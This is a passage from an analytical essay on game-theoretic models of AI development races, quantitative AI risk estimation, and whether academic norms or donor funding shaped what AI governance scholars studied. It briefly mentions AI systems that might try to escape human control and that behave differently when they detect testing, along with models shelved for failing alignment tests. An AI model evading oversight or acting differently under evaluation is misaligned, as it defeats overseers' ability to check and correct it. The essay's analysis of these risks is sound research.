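exp(m·k_i) / [exp(m·k_i) + exp(m·k_j)].

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. A state ahead by 0.3 wins 57% of the time if m is 1 and 86% of the time if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, Δ/e), the formula from Armstrong and colleagues. This confirms the earlier derivation and makes it a special case.

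In the main numerical example, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is lower. An official deciding whether the United States and China should show each other their AI systems would therefore need to know m. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that m is hard to quantify and suggest judging it from how confident the people involved sound about further progress, which seems a rather weak basis for the decision.

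They illustrate the model with four historical races, one for each combination of public or private information and a large or small gap. The missile race of the 1950s fits fairly well as a case of private information and a large gap. The US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, the United States built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 and the Soviet Union only 4. The other cases fit less well. South Africa's nuclear programme is meant to represent a small gap with a capable leader, but the country secretly built six bombs when the superpowers had thousands. The space race is meant to represent high risk, but the failed American satellite launch of December 1957 did not threaten every state with disaster, as the risk in the model does. Because they chose one case for each combination, the cases help to explain the categories but hardly test the theory.

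### Safer technology and closer rivals

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a longer race, in which two states learn about a technology over many rounds. In each round, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Any disaster harms both states.

One result is that making a technology safer can make the race more dangerous. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states use their most powerful version at every stage if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17% each time. Just above 17%, the state that is behind can find it too risky and hold back. Reducing the danger from slightly above 17% to slightly below it would increase the overall chance of a disaster, because the trailing state would stop holding back. Further improvement below that point does reduce the overall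 risk. The result assumes that the two states settle on the safest equilibrium available, which real governments might not manage.

Stafford and colleagues also found that a race is sometimes more dangerous when one side is behind than when the rivals are level. When enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too weak to have much chance of winning, the laggard waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. But a hostile laggard whose technology might work will gamble while it is behind. If it draws level, it becomes more careful, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a tie is the most dangerous position.

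These two answers could support opposite policies towards a country that is behind in AI. The models differ mainly because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose once, while states in Stafford and colleagues' model can wait and learn. Real companies and governments can also wait, which is a reason to prefer the later model on this question. However, states in that model have an unusually good reason to wait, since a state that masters the technology can use it without risk. Stafford and colleagues removed that assumption in an extension and got largely similar results. They still advise against reading the model as a general argument for narrowing or widening the gap between great powers, and suggest that reducing enmity may work better.

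The advice to reduce enmity has the most support across these models. In all three, more enmity either increases the danger or leaves it unchanged. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all three define enmity as how bad it is to lose, which is also what leads competitors to skimp on safety. The models are also closely related, since Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised Armstrong and colleagues' model, and Trager helped to write two of the papers.

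Using a related model in *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that a leader can also sometimes get a laggard to show restraint by sharing other technical discoveries in exchange. When the rewards for being ahead are high, whether the bargain works depends on how far ahead the leader is.

### Would a bigger catastrophe slow the race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) disputes the common assumption that companies would slow down if the possible disaster were bad enough. It argues that a catastrophe harming every competitor equally enters each one's payoffs in the same way, so it cancels out when a competitor compares deploying its AI with waiting. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found that a high enough risk makes perpetual racing unsustainable.

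A simplified calculation shows how both could be right. Suppose that a company gains V by deploying its system instead of waiting, and that a disaster would cost it D. If a rival will deploy anyway and the chance of disaster is the same whatever the company does, deploying is better by V, and D makes no difference. If the company's own decision adds q to the chance of disaster, deploying is better by

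V − qD.

With V = 10 and q = 5%, deploying has a net value of 5 if D is 100 and −5 if D is 300. The dispute therefore depends on how much one company's choice adds to the total danger, an empirical quantity that nobody has measured.

Fudenberg and Koh's model has two firms and a safety threshold, which stands for the progress of safety research and rises at a fixed share g of the firms' maximum speed. There is no risk while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Suppose that racing would make both firms' profits grow at a rate G, and that it carries a constant annual risk λ. Growing in step with safety gives a growth rate of only gG, but no risk. Starting level at the threshold, both firms are better off with the slower pace if

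λ > (1 − g)G.

If racing gives growth of 10% a year and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the annual risk of disaster has to exceed about 5% before firms profit more by slowing down. At an annual risk of 4%, the chance of a disaster within twenty years would be more than half, but firms would still prefer to race because a disaster costs them only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about losses to society would be easier to slow down.

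At intermediate levels of risk, racing and slowing down are both equilibria. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and the mathematics does not determine which outcome occurs. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. RAND's model of the race to AGI suggests that incentives will keep favouring acceleration, though it leaves out some of the complexity of present-day racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 LessWrong post, disputes the usual reading of the race and lets readers enter their own estimates, including one for the probability of doom. If firms race only because they expect others to, credible assurances might be enough to stop them, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would also need penalties or some other change in their incentives.

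Economists disagree about competition too. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that having more firms makes disaster more likely. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect to lose by reaching AGI, because a catastrophe caused by someone else would ruin them anyway. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can cause a race to the bottom, but can also make firms hold back so that their rivals do the risky experimenting.

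### What a proof leaves open

Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions imply that the leader's safety is min(1, Δ/e), and no evidence about real companies could change that. Whether those companies resemble the teams in the model is an empirical question, and political scientists have thought a good deal about what evidence can show on such questions.

In *Modernizing Political Science* (2007), Clarke and Primo argued that models are like maps, which can be useful or useless for a purpose but are neither true nor false. A false assumption can lead to a correct prediction, so a successful prediction does not confirm the model behind it. They added that prediction is a poor standard for models that answer "what if" questions, since those questions concern situations that have not occurred. In *Models-As-Fables*, Johnson similarly argued that political scientists do not use their models for predicting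 and testing.

This defence suits AI risk research perhaps too well, since a model that nobody can test could still count as useful. Lorentzen and colleagues are more demanding. They agree that no test can show a model to be true, but think researchers can use process tracing to check whether it is a good guide to a particular setting, by seeing whether people there knew, believed and did what the model requires. That seems the right standard when someone uses a model to advise a government, because the model can leave out details but has to fit the situation that government faces.

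The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives some support to the assumption that safety work can slow a company down. It says that companies which invest heavily in reducing risks may fall behind faster competitors, for instance by losing customers while they carry out extra tests. It also says that several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long term. The report doesn't estimate enmity, decisiveness or the risk that one company adds.

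Researchers who want numerical results must take these values from other work or assume them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three racing laboratories that go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months. Under a rule common to all three, they would take 69 months. The 18-month figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. The paper also assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, and calculates how much they must care about finishing first to make that choice. On its figures, impatience and indifference to harm suffered by others explain less than a tenth of the haste, so the contest must explain the rest.

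The strength of the rivalry is therefore inferred from whatever behaviour the other causes in the model don't explain. If real laboratories hurry because their executives think the danger is small, this method would attribute their haste to competition. The method also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no strength of rivalry then reproduces the assumed behaviour. Someone as sceptical as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament therefore probably can't use this calibration.

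Experiments can test whether people behave as a model assumes. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with language models in a simple game in which two companies race to develop AI. According to its full title, the language models chose extreme policies and the people varied more. The unsafe choice earns more in each round but raises the chance that the company in front will lose everything at the end. Because only the leader risks that loss, the game is a poor guide to how people would respond to a danger they shared with their rivals.

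### The companies' conduct in 2026

By autumn 2026, AI companies were acting in ways that a simple race-to-the-bottom model would not predict. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. On 29 September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

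The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

OpenAI probably gave something up by shelving a model, so the decision is better evidence than a statement. But nearly all the mathematical models above allow for such restraint. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes full precautions if its lead is large enough. In Stafford and colleagues' model, states often wait until they understand a technology better, and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the leading firm sometimes pauses to let safety catch up. The decision could also have a commercial explanation unrelated to a race, since customers don't want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions.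 A company that withholds a model from customers may also still use it to build the next one. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities for longer.

The calls for mutual limits are even more ambiguous. In June, before Amodei's call, Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris (2026) that companies might support industry-wide rules out of self-interest, because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. That counts somewhat in his model's favor. But executives who were sincerely frightened would also call for limits, and so would large companies that wanted to keep out new competitors, which some critics suspect is the motive. If all three motives make a public call about equally likely, the call is almost no evidence for one over the others.

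Researchers would learn more from how rivals respond when one company holds back, because the models make different predictions about it. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if a company makes a convincing commitment to safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* predicts that they will slow only partially, so one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. Between countries, restraint could even be harmful. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a case in which limits that reduce the leading country's own chance of causing a catastrophe raise the global chance of one, because the follower keeps racing.

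Settling this would take many episodes. Suppose that rivals slow down after a pause 60% of the time under one theory and 30% under another. Each slowdown doubles the odds in favour of the first theory, and each failure to slow down cuts them by a little over two-fifths. Even if the first theory is right, reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about sixteen independent episodes on average. The events of September 2026 do not amount to several independent episodes, because the companies were responding to one another and to the same government. The sample is also biased, since the public is more likely to hear about a model that a company shelves than about one it releases despite poor test results.

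Process tracing could yield more evidence from a single episode. If OpenAI's records showed that managers discussed how far behind their competitors were before shelving the model, that would support the race models. Discussion of only customers and lawsuits would favor the commercial explanation. Outsiders do not have those records, and the companies have little reason to publish them while the race continues.

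### Putting numbers on the risk

Some researchers estimate the risk itself by dividing a harmful event into steps, without modeling the competitors' strategies. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted methods that engineers use for nuclear power and other dangerous industries. They choose representative scenarios, break each one into quantities that can be estimated, and calculate the risk without AI. They then find indicators of how much AI helps, such as test scores, ask experts to translate these into changes in each quantity, and combine the results by computer simulation.

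For a cyberattack, the expected annual damage is

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose that 200 groups each make 5 attempts a year, that 2% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $3 million in damage. The expected damage is $60 million a year. If AI raises the number of attempts by half and doubles the success rate, the damage triples to $180 million. An advantage of such a forecast is that it can be proved wrong. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears in the annual figures, its makers will know to review it.

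The individual estimates can be very uncertain, and multiplying them increases the uncertainty. If each of the four quantities could be wrong by a factor of three and the errors are independent, the product could be wrong by a factor of about nine. If the errors are all in the same direction, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81. Murray and colleagues report ranges for this reason, and acknowledge that there is little data on harm that AI has caused.

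They tested their method mainly on cyberattacks but intend it to cover loss of control over AI as well. This looks difficult, because the method starts from the risk without AI and estimates how much AI adds. Cyberattacks have a baseline because criminals attacked computers long before language models existed. But the risk of losing control of AI is zero without AI, so experts would have to estimate the whole risk instead of a change in a known one. The method would then have the problems of expert elicitation, with no record of past damage to check the estimates against.

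In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) study whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts outside the great powers might contribute to catastrophe on a scale within a factor of ten of great-power war. For escalation to a great-power war, they multiply the rate of smaller conflicts by the chance that great powers join opposing sides, the chance that this leads to escalation, and the chance that attempts to calm the crisis fail. For terrorism, they multiply the rate of attempts by the rate of success and the severity. They then use past cases and published research to judge whether smaller conflicts, in a world with more capable AI, would raise or lower each quantity.

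These judgements use the probability terms of British intelligence reports, such as "likely", but they concern the direction of a change and not its size. "Likely to increase" would be correct whether the chance of escalation rose from 1% to 1.1% or from 1% to 10%. Some of the evidence is also ambiguous about causes. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Cartel members reportedly went to Ukraine to learn about drones, but Kempkey and colleagues point out that the growth in attacks came before those reports.

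They conclude that, at least for escalation and terrorism, there is poor support for the view that smaller conflicts matter much less than great-power war. This is fair if it means that nobody has shown the difference to be large. But they have no estimate of the risk of great-power war to compare with, so their conclusion is not evidence that the difference is small.

They describe how a small war might contribute to loss of control, for example by pressing an army to deploy a system before anyone has tested it properly, or to hand over decisions that its exhausted staff can no longer make. They do not assign parameters to these steps because they think the result would be falsely precise. A numerical estimate would require knowing, among other things, how often a system that could escape human control would try to. Researchers could try to measure this in tests, but the results would be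 of little use for systems that behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

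## Did either side's standards distort what researchers chose to study?

Kempkey and colleagues discussed loss of control without putting numbers on it. Someone who wanted only precise results would have left the subject out. AI risk researchers complain that political scientists have for years chosen questions their methods can answer over questions that matter more. Critics of AI risk research complain that rich donors and unusual assumptions about the future have led the field to neglect dangers that are closer and better understood.

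Both complaints are causal claims, so they need a counterfactual. Suppose a doctoral student drops a thesis on superintelligence and studies voters' opinions of chatbots instead. To show that academic standards distorted the choice, a critic would need to know what the student would have done under other standards, and why the abandoned thesis would have been more valuable. Evidence that journals reward certain methods, such as the extra citations that design-based papers receive, shows only that the student had an incentive to switch, and the student might have lost interest in superintelligence anyway.

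### Large questions in political science

The most detailed account of scholars setting a large question aside comes from a neighbouring field, the social study of technology. Dafoe later told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that he had started a doctorate in a leading department in that field, at Cornell. He wanted to explain patterns that individual choices don't seem to account for, such as the long-term growth in civilisations' energy use, or how quickly Germany and Japan returned to their prewar growth paths after 1945. The department told him that this was technological determinism, roughly the belief that technology drives history, and that nobody serious held it.

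The department's position had some merit. Earlier writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul had treated technology almost as an agent with aims of its own. Later scholars closely studied how people developed particular machines, and found competing visions, dead ends and arguments. Nobody could have predicted the bicycle's design, for example. Dafoe accepts that ethnography and sociology suited the questions these scholars asked. But he complains that they also dismissed claims about long-run patterns, which their methods could not test, and that historians of technology have done very little work on such patterns since.

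Dafoe has a stake in this account, because he wanted to study the questions that the department rejected. Method may not have been the only reason for rejecting them. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that these scholars were tired of hearing people excuse harmful choices as inevitable, and Dafoe agreed that many schools of thought had made that argument, including about AI. The scholars used qualitative methods, so the example doesn't concern causal identification. A discipline could therefore give up its preference for experiments and still dismiss questions that its new preferred method couldn't answer.

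His own career is a case closer to political science. He had planned to wait for tenure before working on AI, but he also believed there was plenty of time. The academic job market and a mistaken forecast may both have kept him away. His later advice to students about framing their work suggests that some of them changed how they described their topic more than what they studied.

In 2021 Xiao argued, in *International cooperation against existential risks*, that international relations scholars had paid too little attention to existential risks from pandemics, climate change and AI. Xiao blamed the field's theories, arguing that scholars who treat states as the main actors tend to define national interests as short-term security and prosperity, put those interests ahead of shared ones, and play down the role of anyone other than governments.

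That explanation has little to do with standards of evidence. There have been many pandemics, and data on climate change are plentiful, so if international relations neglected both of these dangers as well as AI, a shortage of data can't be the main reason. However, scholars have studied climate treaties for decades, so the field's record on climate change is better than Xiao suggests. If they studied climate change but neglected AI, a shortage of data becomes a more plausible reason.

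Some of the neglect may be a matter of vocabulary. *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations*, an essay published by E-International Relations in the first year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, describes existential risk researchers and international relations scholars as largely separate communities. Its main example of an existential risk is nuclear winter after a war between great powers. International relations scholars have written about nuclear war since 1945, mostly without calling it an existential risk.

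The gaps that Tallberg and colleagues found in research on AI governance only partly fit the complaint that strict causal standards drove researchers away. They described existing work on global AI governance as mainly descriptive or policy-oriented and asked for more that was guided by theory. If strict causal standards had driven people away, the remaining work would probably have been narrow and rigorous. But they also noted that most researchers had studied national rules, of which there were already hundreds, so scholars do seem to have chosen topics where there was something to observe.

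The neglect may have other causes. In *AI as Governance*, Farrell says that political scientists have had remarkably little to say about AI, perhaps because they were put off by its technical complexity and by the debate about whether it might outstrip human intelligence. If he is right, speculation about AI deterred some scholars from studying it. Others reject the premise of that speculation. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) call the discussion of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". A scholar who agrees has a reason to ignore superintelligence however much data there is.

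Reputation probably mattered too. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that until quite recently most academics wrote off research on AI alignment as "very fringe". He was talking about AI researchers, who were similarly dismissive even though their field has never made causal identification a condition of publishing.

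### What the discipline's own report covers

By 2026 political scientists had begun paying attention to AI. The American Political Science Association set up a task force in autumn 2025 to identify questions and lay a foundation for the "empirical study" of how AI affects politics and governance (American Political Science Association 2026). Persily and Tucker (2026) collected twelve chapters by close to 60 scholars in *Artificial Intelligence, Politics, and Political Science*. They released drafts in May, well before the book, because the subject was changing so quickly.

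The report's chapters cover campaigns and elections, public opinion, online information, government agencies, national security, jobs and inequality, race and gender, political theory, and the discipline's own research and teaching. Much of this concerns things scholars can already observe. *AI, the Public Sector, and Policymaking* (2026), for instance, sorts governments' uses of AI into 13 categories and examines their growing dependence on private vendors. The abstract of the report's *Introduction* (2026) lists several themes that recur across the chapters, including the power of a few AI companies and the lack of agreed benchmarks for evaluation.

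Extinction, superintelligence and loss of human control do not appear in that abstract, in the abstracts of the chapters on national security and political theory, or in the publisher's description of the finished book, American Political Science Association (2027), which is due in January. Abstracts leave out most of what chapters contain, so some contributors may discuss these dangers, but the editors evidently didn't make them a main theme.

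A preference for answerable questions would not explain this very well, because the contributors did take on large and speculative questions. *AI, Geopolitics, and National Security (Chapter 8)* (2026) examines how AI is changing the ways states gain and use power. It argues that governments are moving away from traditional arms control towards export controls, standards and voluntary commitments, because AI capability is hard to measure or verify. *AI and Political Theory* (2026) considers whether AI systems might have rights, a question at least as speculative as whether people could lose control of them.

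The editors' earlier work may be a better explanation. Stanford Law School's *How Will AI Reshape Politics?* (2026) describes the volume as a successor to Persily and Tucker's 2020 collection on social media and democracy, and quotes Tucker saying that studying social media had helped prepare them for AI. People who have spent years studying elections and online information would naturally start there. They also have their own view of what matters. The book's central argument is that AI's effects on politics depend on regulation, institutions and political choices as well as technological capability. Someone who expects a superintelligent system to overwhelm institutions will think the book misses the main danger, but changing how rigorous the methods are would not settle that disagreement.

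### Caution and its costs

Political scientists can reply that caution protects them from hype. Watts's *Why International Relations Scholars Should Approach AI with Caution* asks whether existing theories of international relations offer any insight into how AI affects geopolitics. In Inkstick's roundtable of scholars, *What Does Artificial Intelligence Really Mean for Global Politics*, one contributor recommends some caution towards systematic claims about AI and warfare, because the effects will depend on the complex ways technology, organisations and culture interact.

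That advice seems right about warfare, since armed forces have often taken a long time to work out how to use a new technology. It is worse advice for predicting what AI systems will be able to do. Forecasters in the 2022 existential risk tournament mostly underestimated progress on mathematics and language tests. A scholar who declined to discuss systems more capable than those of 2022 would have avoided some hype but missed much of what followed.

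Their other reply is that political scientists have always used several methods. Most of the international relations work that Torreblanca and colleagues counted had no causal design, so scholars could have written about an AI catastrophe using history, political theory or a mathematical model, and a few did. This reply is strong for the discipline as a whole but weaker for young scholars who need jobs at leading universities, where design-based work is more common. Strict causal standards may have discouraged some of them, but are unlikely to be the main reason international relations scholars overall wrote so little about AI.

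### Assumptions and money in AI risk research

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that one outlook, which they call the techno-utopian approach, has dominated the study of existential risk since the philosopher Nick Bostrom's papers of the early 2000s. It combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in people becoming something beyond present-day humans. Total utilitarians aim for the greatest total well-being, including that of people who don't yet exist. Strong longtermists think effects on the far future should often decide what people do now.

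These beliefs can influence what counts as a risk. Cremer and Kemp read Bostrom's original definition as implying that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without much new technology would be an existential catastrophe, just as extinction would. They doubt that many people would agree. They cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, but acknowledge that nobody has properly surveyed the world's population about the far future.

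Cremer and Kemp argue that looking for a single hazard that could kill everyone leads the field to give priority to more speculative risks. A researcher looking for such a hazard has to imagine how it would cause extinction. Scientists know a lot about climate change, which limits the stories anyone can tell about it. Much less is known about advanced AI, so a researcher can tell a seemingly more complete story about how it kills everyone, and others can't yet rule the story out. Cremer and Kemp would prefer researchers to ask how much any process, including climate change, adds to the overall chance of extinction, for instance by leaving societies less able to cope with the next shock.

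Critics say that political scientists avoid AI because there is too little data, and that existential risk researchers favour it for the same reason. Both could be true, since the two groups have different members and audiences. But Cremer and Kemp do more to show that such a bias could arise than that it did. Existential risk researchers might also rank AI first because it is in fact more dangerous, and Cremer and Kemp's argument can't rule this out.

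Cremer and Kemp's best example is Toby Ord's policy advice on AI. In *The Precipice*, Ord ranked AI as the largest contributor to existential risk over the next century. Cremer and Kemp say he accepted that slowing AI development could help, yet recommended research on aligned AGI instead of a delay, a moratorium or democratic control, and that a British think tank's report repeated the advice. They suspect the advice rests on an unstated assumption that nobody can stop the technology. People who assumed that would have had little reason to study how to stop it. If the assumption did narrow the field, it now has much less influence, because prominent members, including Lifland and colleagues, openly call for a pause or a slowdown.

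In his 2020 essay on AI governance, Dafoe described three perspectives within the field. One is concerned with a single superintelligent system or a few, another with a varied ecology of AI systems, and the third with AI as a general-purpose technology that might increase inequality or undermine nuclear deterrence. He wanted all three, and said the field should be a "Metropolis" with close ties to social science and policymaking instead of an isolated "Island". His centre's work was fairly broad, including Zhang's opinion surveys and support for Ding's history of industrial revolutions. However, he also observed that people most concerned about existential risk often put the superintelligence perspective first, which is roughly what Cremer and Kemp say.

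The complaint also concerns funding. Cremer and Kemp write that institutions studying existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars from philanthropists, and that wealthy donors often hold advisory positions too. Transformer reports that one donor, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on "navigating transformative AI". The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. The figure shows that the donor is large, but measuring how concentrated the funding is would also require knowing what everyone else gave.

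Drezner, the political scientist who reviewed Ding's book, has suggested that anyone willing to spend money on dangers that seem decades away has an outsized influence, because few interest groups form around them. He expects scholars to gravitate towards wealthy donors and avoid contradicting them. He offered this as a conjecture in a blog post that is rude about plutocrats and bad science fiction, and he wants other foundations to pay for better ideas. He wrote the post after teaching a course on the end of the world, so at least one political scientist was already teaching the subject.

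If Drezner is right that few others would have paid for this research, the donors probably created more research than they displaced. A philosopher who takes a grant to study AI might otherwise have written about Kant. To show displacement, a critic would need to find people who took money to study extinction but would otherwise have studied, say, errors in automated welfare systems. There must be some, but nobody seems to have counted them. The donors could also have narrowed the range of views, even if they enlarged the field, if most of the people who joined had learned the same assumptions.

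The most direct testimony that researchers changed what they studied comes from a former OpenAI employee, who told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff reviewed papers before publication, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is evidence that the review affected researchers' choices as well as their incentives, but it comes from one anonymous person. The pressure also seems to have discouraged research on AI's dangers. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides.

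### What the publication counts show

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety and reliability work than any major American university it tracks. Only 4% of the companies' papers cover high-stakes topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liability. The paper argues that business incentives increasingly shape the companies' priorities.

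In the same count, 6% of academic papers covered those high-stakes subjects. University researchers usually don't sell chatbots, yet they neglected these subjects almost as much as the companies did, which is a reason to doubt that business incentives explain most of this gap. The university researchers may have been following the companies' lead, or the subjects may be hard to study without data on how people use the products. The comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

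*AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act* (2025) uses text mining to find the main subjects of AI governance research and the countries that lead it. Studies like this describe what people published, not what they would otherwise have written, so it is risky to infer from them that one kind of research displaced another. Suppose a field grows from 50 papers a year to 500, while its papers on extinction grow from 30 to 100. Their share falls from 60% to 20%, although their number more than triples. A critic on either side could pick the figure that suited them.

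The charge that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms has the same gap in evidence. AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and longtermist abstractions* argues that large hypothetical numbers direct attention to imagined catastrophes and away from immediate harms that are harder to quantify. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on newspaper readers don't cover research centres, where hiring one person to study extinction can mean not hiring another to study discrimination.

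### Talk of a race

AI risk researchers may also have influenced the competition they were studying. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI development as a race could itself be dangerous. Officials who believe a rival is racing may cut corners on safety and think that cooperating would make them lose. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh asked researchers to describe AI development in ways that encourage collaboration.

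Dafoe's essay says that developers will have a strong incentive to cut corners if they *perceive* themselves to be in an intense race that only one of them can win. An article warning about an AI race could plausibly help create that perception, even if its author wants the opposite.

There is little evidence that researchers' warnings led American and Chinese officials to think in terms of a race, and the officials had other reasons to do so. Tallberg and colleagues, for example, cite a Chinese government plan that presents AI as a way to improve the country's competitiveness. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 experiment can't settle the matter, because every group in it read something about a race. Adding a group that didn't would take few resources and meet even the strictest methodological standards, but it would show how the language affects the public, not how it affects officials.

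The idea of a race may have had more influence on the research. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model begins with teams already competing to finish first, and several later models do the same. Researchers can use these models to study what makes a race more dangerous, but not why one starts or whether the competitors are only imagining it. Some people in the field noticed this problem. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both worked at Cambridge centres concerned with the long-term future of AI, published their warning in the same year as Dafoe's research agenda.

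### Papers and people

Defenders of early AI governance research can argue that it was worthwhile even if much of it was too speculative to establish anything, because the papers were never its main benefit. In his 2020 essay, Dafoe contrasted two ways of valuing research. On the "product model", research is worth funding for its written answers to specific questions, as with work on a vaccine. On the "field building model", most of the value comes from the people involved learning about the subject, meeting one another, gaining authority, training junior researchers, and being ready to advise when somebody has to make a decision.

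Dafoe estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lies outside the written findings. He gave no calculation, and the figure matters a good deal. If a share *s* of the value lies outside the papers, the research as a whole is worth

1 / (1 − s)

times as much as the papers alone. At 80% the multiple is five. It would be two at 50% and ten at 90%, so quite ordinary disagreement about a guess changes the apparent value of a research programme fivefold.

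By Dafoe's estimate, a university that judges researchers by their publications would overlook four-fifths of what they contribute. Suppose one researcher's papers are worth 2 units and he trains nobody, while another's papers are worth 1 and her students and advice are worth 4. A hiring committee that reads only the papers will choose the first, even though the second contributes more. Judging by papers is still defensible, because other scholars can check a paper, whereas almost anyone can claim to have improved a field's connections and judgement. Dafoe thought it might still be best to concentrate on producing good papers, because the other benefits tend to follow. He compared this to government funding of basic science, which rewards the merits of the research even though politicians often justify it by the skilled people and new businesses it produces.

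His estimate creates a harder problem when the research is wrong. A mistaken paper has failed on the product model, but on the field building model it may still have succeeded if it trained a capable person or gave someone credibility with a minister. Dafoe's list of benefits included giving authority and prestige to people with thoughtful perspectives on long-term risks. Somebody has to decide whose perspective is thoughtful, and the people best placed to do so are usually those who already run and fund the field. Cremer and Kemp's worry about a small group with similar values applies more strongly to this selection than to any single paper.

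Some evidence suggests that the field did prepare people. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, where his team's work led to the company's framework for managing extreme risks. He told 80,000 Hours that Jade Leung, who had worked closely with him at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had become chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and he named several other prominent people who had spent time at the Centre. Some of the field's questions have also become practical. In his essay, Dafoe gave the example of international control of AI, predicting that any plan written many years in advance would almost certainly fail but that the attempt would leave people better prepared. Six years later, the United States and China agreed to talk about superintelligence.

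These careers show that governments and companies wanted people who had thought about AI early, when there were few others to hire, but not that those people made better decisions than someone with ordinary training in arms control or regulation would have. Nor has anyone shown that the early research contributed to the agreement between Washington and Beijing. The careers could also support the complaint about narrowness, since a small group that trained together now advises both the companies and the governments that oversee them.

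Some campaigners within the AI safety movement have a different complaint, that too much of its policy research is abstract and too few people draft laws or talk to legislators. One of them estimated in 2025, from job titles on public websites, that the United States had three to four AI governance researchers for every advocate. That campaigner ran an advocacy group that most of the movement's large donors had refused to fund, which is a reason for some caution about the estimate. A move towards conventional social science would not satisfy these campaigners, because by their standard a careful economic estimate of AI's effect on productivity is as remote from legislation as a speculative scenario.

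### Finding out what went unstudied

Nobody appears to have measured what political scientists or AI governance researchers would have studied under different incentives. A donor could estimate the effect of its grants with a method political scientists already use, comparing applicants who narrowly won grants with those who narrowly missed, since the two groups should be much alike. Suppose that three years later 70 of 100 narrow winners and 60 of 100 narrow losers are working on extinction risk. The grants would then have changed what about 10 in every 100 winners studied, and the losers' work would suggest what those 10 would otherwise have done.

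But with groups of that size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +23 percentage points, so the grants might have had no effect. Detecting a 10-point difference reliably would take about 350 people in each group, and AI governance has probably never had that many near misses.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 could provide another test. Its founder was a major donor to work on existential risk, and that money disappeared suddenly, for reasons unrelated to anyone's research. Someone could compare what FTX's grantees studied before and after the collapse with what similar researchers with other donors studied. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, which gave everyone a new reason to change subject, so the comparison would work only if ChatGPT affected both groups about equally.

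Academic incentives might be easier to study, because scholars' publication lists are public. If the need for publishable results keeps political scientists away from large questions, more of them should take up such questions after getting tenure, as Dafoe had planned to do. People's interests also change with age, so a researcher would need to compare these political scientists with scholars of the same age in countries without a tenure system. Even a clear result would show only that people had changed subject. To call the change a distortion, someone would still have to argue that the question they gave up was more important.

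## How much evidence is enough when AI changes faster than studies can be finished?

A ten-year study of AI would mostly describe systems that people had stopped using, whereas a ten-year study of how tenure affects scholars' choice of subject could still be useful, because universities change slowly. Even when researchers can run a proper experiment on AI, the result may come too late for officials, who have to decide on whatever evidence exists.

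### How quickly findings go out of date

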